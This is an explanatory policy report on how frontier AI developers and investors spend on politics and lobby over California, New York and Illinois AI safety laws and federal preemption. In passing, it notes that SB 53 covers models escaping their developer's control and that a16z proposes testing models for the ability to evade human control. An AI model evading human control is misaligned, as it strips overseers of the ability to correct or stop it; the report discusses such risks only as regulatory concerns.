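# Frontier AI developers' political spending and positions on US state AI safety laws, 2024–2026

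## How companies can influence state AI laws

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote safety laws covering these companies. The companies, their executives and their investors responded with letters and lobbying, and from August 2025 they also gave large sums to political groups. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the amount raised by one network, Leading the Future, at $125 million. The money came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules to replace state laws. Anthropic has given $40 million to a rival group, Public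 First Action, which wants stronger AI safeguards.

### Why the states wrote the rules

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no safety law for frontier developers. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, the federal government worried that regulation would discourage AI development and actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue for now, but thinks the Democratic majorities elected in November could bring a federal standard.

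A large state's law also has effects well beyond its borders, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, concludes that the three states' similar laws already amount to a de facto national standard. A developer that objects to a rule in California or New York therefore has national reasons to fight it there.

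A typical state AI safety law requires developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Center Forward (2026) lists duties of this kind in California's SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

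Violations of these duties carry modest fines. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A first fine is therefore at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, so the publicity probably matters more to it than the fine.

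The four bills, in order:

- SB 1047 (California): the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.
- SB 53 (California): Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
- RAISE Act (New York): Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in late 2025.
- SB 315 (Illinois): Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duties begin a year later.

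The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the SB 1047 fight, state bills focused more on transparency and less on legal liability for harm. Illinois then became the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Federal preemption: floors and ceilings

A company that dislikes a state law can fight it in the state capital or ask Congress to preempt it. Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. *Federal Preemption* (Sykes and Vanatko, 2019), a primer for Congress, explains that preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land".

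How much state law stays in force depends on whether Congress sets a minimum standard (a floor), which states may exceed, or a maximum (a ceiling), which they may not. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of a floor in the Clean Water Act, which displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but leaves stricter ones in force.

If Congress only required every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, Illinois could keep its audits as long as the federal law set a floor. If the law instead set a ceiling covering the whole subject of frontier safety, Illinois would lose its audits even though Congress had not replaced them. Congress does not always have to state the ceiling explicitly. According to the same Congressional Research Service primer, the Supreme Court has sometimes struck down state laws because they interfered with a ceiling that Congress meant to set.

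A moratorium bans the enforcement of state AI laws for a fixed period, and it may or may not come with federal rules. Two drafts from 2026 show how much "preemption" proposals can differ. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. A company that asks for "a federal framework" could mean either of these or something weaker.

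### What each channel leaves on the record

No filing rule requires a company to publish its letters to a governor, so a letter becomes public when the company posts it or the governor's office releases it. California's legislative committees publish lists of the organisations for and against each bill, so a company's formal position there is usually easy to find, but its private requests for amendments are much harder to trace.

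Public records of registered lobbying are limited. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires quarterly reports that give the client, a rounded dollar total, the issues and bills, and the chambers or agencies contacted. Lobbyists need not report which side the client took or which members they met. States keep their own registers. In California, a company files quarterly reports that name the bills it lobbied on but not its position on them. These reports may not be due until after a bill is signed. For example, Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, but companies had until the end of October to report their lobbying from July to September.

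A company can also lobby through a trade association. One such group, CCIA, discusses the California and New York bills in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). The association's name appears on the letter and the lobbying report, and outsiders rarely learn which member pushed for the position or how much it pays in dues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018), trade associations follow much the same disclosure rules as politically active nonprofits, filing a yearly return with the IRS whose public copy omits donors' names.

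Super PACs face the strictest rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It pays for independent expenditures, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the enforcer of federal campaign finance law, defines in *Other filers* as communications that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat and are made without any campaign's involvement. Political committees file quarterly or monthly reports that itemise every donor above $200, according to PolicyRisk's plain-language version of the statute. The FEC data compiled in Citation Needed's *Public First* include donors' employers, job titles and dates of gifts.

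PACs must disclose their election spending much sooner than their donors. Until the 20th day before an election, a PAC that spends $10,000 on a race must report it within 48 hours, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports*. After that, it must report spending of $1,000 within 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*. Each report gives the payee, amount, purpose and candidate. Donors' names can take months to appear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First on 4 May 2026, but the filings that disclosed it weren't released until mid-July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Some groups time their fundraising so that donors' names come out only after the primary. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, describes one that did in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals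 Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, and concedes that the law allows it.

All of that applies to federal races, while groups that spend on state races are subject to state rules. State races are the more direct target for a company worried about state AI laws. Meta gave $20 million to its own PAC for California and $45 million to another for the other states, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Both contributions are publicly disclosed under Meta's name.

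Of these channels, 501(c)(4) nonprofits, named for a section of the tax code, disclose the least. They may lobby without limit and do some election work, so long as politics is not their primary activity. In practice, people take that to mean less than half of their spending, according to *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. A nonprofit that buys election ads itself must report them once they pass $250, on deadlines like those for PACs, under the federal rule in eCFR's *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?* It must then also name anyone who gave more than $200 "for the purpose of furthering an independent expenditure", as the FEC words it in its summary of a court case on the issue. Donors who give for general purposes can stay anonymous. A federal court threw out a looser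 FEC rule, in force until 2018, that required nonprofits to name only donors who had paid for the particular ad being reported. Almost nobody earmarks money so narrowly.

Nonprofits can also run ads that avoid the word "vote". Public First Action ran an ad that praised a New Jersey congressman, Josh Gottheimer, and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer notes that the IRS does not necessarily count such ads as political activity. Once a sponsor has spent more than $10,000 in a year on television or radio ads that name a candidate shortly before an election, it must report them the next day. This rule does not apply to online ads. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), by The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to the industry, highlights a WIRED report that Build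 American AI had spread its message through influencers' ads on TikTok and Instagram that did not disclose who was behind them.

Finally, executives can give their own money. If they give to a super PAC, their names and employers appear in its reports. They and other staff can also give to a company PAC, which may donate directly to candidates. Anthropic set one up in April 2026, and federal law caps each employee's gift to it at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The filings don't show whether an executive's gift also expresses the company's wishes. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs, that Brockman gave in a personal capacity and that OpenAI does not direct Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently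 candid about Leading the Future* replies that the statement omits that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on the network's creation. Campaign finance reports would not show such advice because giving it costs nothing.

### One dollar, from company to advertisement

A company could give a dollar to Public First Action without restricting its use, and the nonprofit could choose to spend it on a congressional race.

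1. The company pays the nonprofit. Neither has to tell the FEC. The public knows about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them.
2. The nonprofit pays a super PAC. The super PAC reports the money and gives the donor's name as Public First Action. Here the company drops out of the record.
3. The super PAC may pass the dollar to a sister PAC. Public First sent $4 million of the $4.4 million it had disbursed to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, according to Koltai. Both PACs file reports, so a patient reader can follow this step.
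4. The last PAC buys an advertisement and reports the payee and the candidate within a day or two. One such ad supports Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, and the buyer is Defending Our Values, the network's Republican PAC. It does not mention AI.

By Koltai's figures, Public First Action had sent about $24 million this way by November 2026. None of it should be Anthropic's money, because Anthropic (2026) says that it gave both its $20 million donations for public education and policy work and that Public First Action cannot use them to influence any candidate's election. The $24 million must then have come from other donors, whom the group does not name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made the same calculation in the spring, when the sum was $5.5 million, and noted the irony that the group lists accountability and transparency first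 among its AI policy issues.

The restriction on Anthropic's gifts is real, but it has less effect than it seems to, because money for education still helps the election work indirectly. It covers costs that other donors would otherwise have to meet. Politics must also stay below roughly half of the nonprofit's spending, so every extra dollar spent on education raises the amount it can spend on politics. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the first gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. By then, many news reports had assumed that the money would pay for campaign ads.

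The main committee of the Leading the Future network is itself a super PAC, so its filings list the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz as donors. Spending by its affiliates is harder to trace. Leading the Future has sent $20 million each to two of them, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big had reported 96.8 per cent of its spending as payments to one newly formed company, and American Mission 94.4 per cent to another, formed on the same day. It alleges that both companies are shells that hide the firms doing the work.

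The filings show a good deal about the money but much less about what a company wanted. To judge that, one has to compare what the company said with what it did when the bills arrived. OpenAI says that it supports "thoughtful regulation" and strong safety standards. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation to Public First Action, it wrote that good governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself. Nearly all the frontier developers have said at some point that they wanted oversight.

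## The case for one federal rulebook in place of state laws

Most of the companies and investors who object to state AI safety laws accept that AI needs some rules, but they want Congress to write them. Leading the Future's first ad against Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-authored the RAISE Act, attacked the law as part of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that a "pro-growth, pro-innovation" policy would work best through a national framework, according to Spiegelstuff (2026), a blog that reposted The Hill's article on the ad. A year earlier, Google had used nearly the same phrase as the ad in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which urged the Trump administration to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development".

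Meta complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" when it launched a super PAC for state races, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). In the same statement, Meta called state lawmakers "uniquely positioned" to keep America ahead, so it seems to want friendly state lawmakers at least as much as a federal law.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has written the fullest version of the case. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, set out much of it in early 2025. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) argues that Texas and California should not set national AI policy, just as they did not set American policy in the space race.

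### Three proposals that share a name

"Preemption" covers at least three proposals, and a company can support one while opposing another.

The bluntest proposal is a moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them. Perault raised it in February 2025 as a way to gather evidence before states acted, without quite endorsing it. Meraz (2025) endorsed it in a letter to Congress from the startup Zella Life, calling a moratorium "an opportunity for a reset" after which Congress would write clear standards. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for a similar "AI learning period". The problem with all of these proposals is that companies get relief before Congress passes federal rules. Companies then have less reason to help pass those rules, and nothing obliges Congress to pass them.

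Others would combine preemption with federal rules. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from late 2025, would have Congress regulate how companies develop models while states police harmful uses. Developers of the more powerful models would publish a short list of facts about them, and a federal office would test models for dangerous abilities. Leading the Future's nonprofit spent $10 million on a campaign for "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*, but that phrase could describe strict rules or hardly any. Google made a narrower request, for a "unified national framework" to replace only the state laws that affect frontier models, but did not list the duties the framework would contain.

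The narrowest proposal is preemption limited to frontier safety. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) supports overriding state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. The framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models and track progress towards AI that improves itself. State laws on deepfakes or hiring would remain in force. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

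OpenAI took a different position in March 2025, when Lehane (2025), writing to the White House on its behalf, proposed a partnership with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that joined would be protected from state rules on "frontier model security", such as SB 1047. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, said the idea "confuses me a little bit", according to The Verge Today (2025), which noted that OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the state laws. OpenAI still wants to preempt nearly the same state rules, but it now accepts binding federal duties and wants them to come first.

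### The cost of many different laws

Perault gives the example of a messaging app that had to work one way in Florida and another in California. Users would be exasperated, and the company's engineers would spend their time on different state requirements instead of on the product. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills by March 2025. Two months later, Meraz wrote that there were more than 600.

Those totals count proposed AI bills of every kind. A frontier developer faces three state laws on frontier safety, and the three are very similar. New York's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident match California's almost word for word, partly because New York amended its law in March 2026 to align with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment adopted California's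 revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Even OpenAI now writes that the state laws can help "reduce fragmentation".

The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls some of New York's remaining provisions "a marked departure" from California's. Illinois added audits. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and each new state can add its own provisions. The duties in New York's law also apply on top of those in other laws, so a company that has complied in California still has to comply in New York.

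Perhaps the best argument for a single federal rulebook comes from President Trump, whom Richards quotes as saying that under fifty sets of laws, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". A developer will usually build its models to the strictest standard it faces. Compliance therefore costs less than the idea of fifty rulebooks suggests, but one state's legislature sets policy for people who never voted for it. The obvious reply is that Congress can end this whenever it passes a law. California and New York have prepared for part of that by letting their regulators accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules instead of their own, provided the federal rules are at least equivalent.

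### Two companies under three laws

Another argument for a federal rulebook is that paperwork costs startups proportionally more than large companies. Perault writes that big platforms may have "hundreds or even thousands of lawyers", while some startups have no full-time lawyer at all. The argument is right as general economics, but a startup needs to spend money on compliance only if the law applies to it. A compliance officer who costs $300,000 a year takes 0.6 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 million, and 0.006 per cent at one with $5 billion.

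SB 53 applies to companies that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, a training run of that size would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost, but few companies with $50 million in revenue could pay it without a lot of outside investment.

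A startup that builds its product on someone else's model therefore has no duties under SB 53 or New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which uses the same threshold.

If the startup does train such a model, both laws classify it by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. The table counts each main duty once per state.

| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
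|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Both companies | Both companies |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Both, within 15 days | Both, within 72 hours |
| Alert the authorities within 24 hours to an imminent danger to life | Both companies | Both companies |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Both companies | Both companies |
| Protect employees who raise safety concerns | Both companies | No such duty |
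| Publish and follow a safety framework | $5 billion developer | $5 billion developer |
| Review the framework yearly and explain major changes | $5 billion developer | $5 billion developer |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | $5 billion developer | $5 billion developer |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $5 billion developer | $5 billion developer |
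| Make no misleading statements about following the framework | $5 billion developer | $5 billion developer |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | No such duty | $5 billion developer |
| Pay a share of the regulator's costs | No such duty | $5 billion developer |
| Total for the $50 million startup | 5 | 4 |
| Total for the $5 billion developer | 10 | 11 |

Counted separately, the two states' laws give the developer 21 duties, but nine appear in both, so 12 are distinct. The developer can write and publish a single framework for both states. If it reports incidents within New York's 72 hours, it will normally meet California's deadline too. The startup has nine duties counted the same way, but four appear in both laws, so five are distinct.

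Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern, and KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the other two laws. By a coarser count, it gives the $5 billion developer five main duties: a safety framework, public reporting on catastrophic risks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and an independent audit. Only the audit is new, and it brings the developer's total across the three states to 13 different duties. The startup would have at most the lighter duties, because Illinois uses the same revenue threshold.

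The startup's burden is even lighter than the count suggests. New York's penalty clause covers only developers above the revenue threshold, and the facts a small developer must publish in California are similar to those in a16z's own proposal. Under that proposal, developers would disclose who built a model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages, its types of input and output, and its terms of use. California's SB 53 requires the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, plus a website and a way to contact the developer.

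Earlier drafts of SB 53 posed a greater risk to startups. A California Assembly committee analysis of the bill describes an amendment that set the revenue threshold at $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. A successful AI company can still grow past that threshold quickly, and a startup controlled by a large company has to count its parent's revenue as its own. These are real problems for a few firms, but hardly for startups in general, which a16z calls "Little Tech".

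### What anyone knows about compliance costs

There is very little evidence of what it costs to comply with differing state AI laws, and people with a stake in the answer paid for most of it. Perault's two papers on state regulation give no dollar figure for complying with a frontier safety law, and Lehane's section on preemption counts bills rather than estimating costs. Meta told the White House that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*. NetChoice (2025), a trade association that Google and Meta help fund, claims "impossible compliance burdens" and cites startups that are delaying their AI plans, but those startups are in Europe, where the law is much broader than SB 53.

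If the $5 billion developer needed twenty people at $500,000 each to comply with all three laws, it would spend $10 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The true cost could be several times higher and still be a small share of revenue. At least part of the cost will be known in New York, because the state's regulator must divide its operating costs among the large developers and bill them.

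### National security and China

Google calls the regulation of frontier models "properly a federal prerogative". That is a reasonable argument on national security, because the federal government has the intelligence agencies, the weapons laboratories and the staff with security clearances. Lehane proposed a single "front door" through which companies could get classified threat intelligence and test their models on secure federal premises. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53, cannot provide either service.

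SB 53 requires the company, not the state office, to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The company must publish a summary of its assessment but may redact whatever would harm national security. Federal testing could run alongside this. The expertise argument is a good reason for Congress to pass a law, but a much weaker one for removing state laws while no federal law exists. The case for removing them would become stronger if a state started deciding which models companies may release.

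In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Kevin Frazier argued for a single federal rulebook on constitutional grounds. He said that matters affecting the country's economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, and that states do not gain the authority to act when it fails to. The courts have allowed states more power than that. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California law on pork that forced farmers in other states to change how they kept their pigs.

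Supporters of a single federal rulebook also cite competition with China. Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Fortune (2025). Perault argues that American developers will spend their resources on state compliance, fall behind, and lose their users to foreign rivals. Lehane adds, correctly, that states can enforce their laws against American companies more easily than against Chinese ones. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model that operates in New York, wherever its developer is, but New York would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory whose model anyone can download.

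The China argument depends on how much the state laws slow American developers down. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so much of SB 53 makes compulsory what they were doing anyway. A single training run costs over $100 million, so the expense of writing these documents seems unlikely to make an American company lose its lead. And a16z, Google and OpenAI made the argument in early 2025, before any of the three laws was in force, so they could only predict a slowdown.

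Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* is harsher. It charges that OpenAI and Meta used the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. (Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Anthropic also cited DeepSeek in its own submission, but as a reason for the government to test powerful models.

### Regulating uses or regulating development

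a16z's most distinctive argument would apply to a federal safety law as much as to a state one. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writes that if someone uses a hammer to hurt a person, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how companies make hammers. The early internet grew the same way, since lawmakers regulated websites and left the underlying protocols alone. Fraud is already illegal with or without AI, so on this view rules about how engineers build models add costs and protect nobody. In an interview in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Perault called such rules "a tax on math".

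This argument is persuasive for ordinary fraud, but less so for the catastrophic harms that SB 53 addresses. Punishing the attacker after a biological attack does little for the victims, and no attacker could pay for the damage. SB 53 also covers models that escape their developer's control, in which case there may be no human user to punish. There are also precedents besides hammers. Governments regulate how companies design aircraft and test drugs because the potential harm is too serious to wait for.

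According to Platformer, Google told the White House that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". If the law applies only to users, and developers are not liable for what users do, no one has a legal duty to check whether a model is dangerous before its release.

Perault's side has a better complaint about how these laws pick out models. The Carnegie Endowment records an objection raised in the fight over SB 1047 that a fixed computing threshold can catch routine work and miss smaller models with worrying abilities. SB 53 kept a computing threshold. It requires a state agency to review the definition every year from 2027, but the agency can only recommend changes.

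By late 2025, a16z had moved somewhat away from its position that the law should regulate the misuse of AI rather than the models themselves. Its roadmap suggests that a federal office test models, before anyone has misused them, for help with biological and nuclear attacks and for "the ability to evade human control".

The roadmap is also a poor match for the worry about startups. It would stop states from regulating model development, which is the area the three safety laws cover and one where few startups work. States could still regulate harmful uses under consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health law, so a startup that sells a hiring tool or a therapy chatbot would still have to deal with fifty states.

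## The case for state safety laws until Congress acts

Most people who defend the state safety laws would also prefer a federal one. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that Congress was a better place for frontier safety rules than "a patchwork of state regulations". Google and Leading the Future use a similar phrase to argue against such laws. The two sides disagree about what should happen until Congress passes a law. Anthropic argued that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

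Amodei, its chief executive, expanded on this in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The consumer group Public Citizen used the same argument against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, saying that nobody can predict which harms the next decade will bring.

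Three states passed frontier safety laws within two years of the SB 1047 veto while Congress passed none, which supports the case for state laws. But the states are also slow by Amodei's standard. Illinois's audit requirements begin in January 2028, eighteen months after Pritzker signed the law, and auditors will probably examine models that didn't exist when the legislature wrote the rules.

Precedent also supports leaving state laws in place until Congress writes its own. The Carnegie Endowment looked at how Congress has treated state laws on emerging technology and found that Congress does not usually override them without a federal replacement.

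### Promises that a company can drop

By 2025 most of the large developers published safety frameworks, so SB 53's supporters had to explain why California should require them. Anthropic argued that competition gives each company a reason to cut its testing, even if all of them would rather keep it, because a developer that spends two months testing a model loses two months to a rival that skips the tests. A law that binds every large developer removes most of the advantage of skipping them.

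One small example is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, in March 2025. Google called the release experimental and published the model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model, whatever schedule they would prefer.

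Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, based the second bill on advice from a group of academics and industry experts that Newsom had assembled. Anthropic describes the group's approach as "trust but verify". Under SB 53, companies still decide how to manage the risks, but they must disclose how they do so and can be fined for breaking their own rules.

SB 53 protects the public less than it might seem to, because a developer may weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. The law punishes false statements about the change, but it doesn't stop a company that is willing to take the criticism.

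### Reverse federalism, step by step

OpenAI, which in March 2025 had asked for a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government, now accepts that promises are not enough. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote in September that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wants mandatory national rules, and until they exist he wants states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He calls the route from one to the other reverse federalism:

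1. A few states pass similar frontier safety laws, as California, New York and Illinois have done.
2. Other states copy the common safeguards instead of inventing their own.
3. The matching laws add up to "a de facto national baseline".
4. Congress turns that baseline into federal law.
5. The federal law overrides state laws on the same risks. This step comes from the policy agenda that OpenAI published in June; Lehane's paper does not mention preemption.

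If states copy one another's laws, they could all end up stuck with whatever the first one enacted. Lehane anticipates this: "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place." Later laws can add requirements, as has happened with audits. California and New York passed laws without them, Illinois added them, and OpenAI now supports independent audits in a Massachusetts bill as well. If Massachusetts passes the bill, the common standard will have gained an audit requirement. Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's commentary site, calls this a ratchet and counts roughly ten months between the self-reporting laws and third-party auditing.

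Lehane's paper also endorsed four California bills that were then on their way to Newsom. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. SB 1119 covers children's use of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards. OpenAI would rather have the federal government set the standards for assessors, because assessors need access to very sensitive information, but Lehane thinks California can start the work.

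Reverse federalism relies on the idea that states try out rules before the nation adopts them, and CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" on AI. But by December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months, and no Illinois audit had taken place. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, which would have meant adopting audits before Illinois had any results from them. So far the states have shown that such laws can pass and that developers will accept them, but not that the laws prevent accidents.

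### When federal law should take over

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect Congress to override the states on frontier safety eventually, but they set different conditions. OpenAI asks for a "comprehensive" federal framework, though Lehane would accept an imperfect bill if it "materially raises the safety bar". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposals it released alongside Amodei's essay, opposes preemption unless the federal law is "at least as strong" as the company's own framework. That framework includes independent evaluation, a security programme, fines tied to global revenue and government power to block or deter dangerous releases.

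If Congress enacted SB 53's duties, added Illinois's audits and required federal testing of the most capable models, OpenAI could probably accept preemption of state laws in return. The package resembles its June agenda. It would not meet Anthropic's condition for preemption, because the government still could not block a release.

Anthropic's stated position is therefore the more protective of state law, but its conduct in Congress does not fully match that position. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The department could block a model only by winning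 in a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgement. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that since 2024 the company had accepted preemption only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard", and that the draft did not contain everything it wanted. He promised to revise the text so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that the draft was not a very strong standard. He is clearly right about evaluators, because Anthropic's June framework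 had called on governments and industry to set standards for them, and the draft fell short of that.

Other defenders of state law want Congress to set a floor that states can exceed, rather than a ceiling. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, proposes "a strong federal floor", and Public Citizen takes the same view. Lori Trahan has moved towards it. The House bill that she and Jay Obernolte introduced, now called the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan's November summary calls for "floor preemption".

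Reverse federalism could continue after a federal law takes effect only if that law were a floor, because a ceiling would stop states from adding duties for Congress to adopt later. OpenAI doesn't ask for a floor in its agenda, and neither does Anthropic in its framework. The drawback of a floor is that somebody has to decide which of two laws is more protective, which isn't obvious if, for example, one state wants faster incident reports and another wants more detailed ones.

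### The regulatory capture charge

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In Sacks's version, a large company welcomes costly rules because they cost smaller rivals proportionally more. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, that Leading the Future also believes regulation entrenches incumbents.

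Amodei (2025) replied to Sacks's post a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them use Anthropic's models.

Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because a small company that trains a frontier model still has some duties under SB 53. His point about customers is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only startups that buy access to Claude, Anthropic's model. Startups that train their own models are competitors, and a regulatory capture strategy would target them.

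The thresholds are better evidence. The table applies the existing state laws and the federal rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to four hypothetical companies and to Anthropic. Anthropic's proposal would lower the computing threshold from the two states' 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>25</sup>, but would cover a developer only if it also has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

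| Company | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anthropic's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Startup building on another company's model, $50 million revenue | No duties | No duties |
| Small developer, 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, $50 million revenue, $200 million on research | Lighter duties | No duties |
| New laboratory, 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, no revenue, $1.2 billion on research | Lighter duties | All duties |
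| Mid-sized developer, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, $600 million AI revenue | No duties | All duties |
| Anthropic | All duties | All duties |

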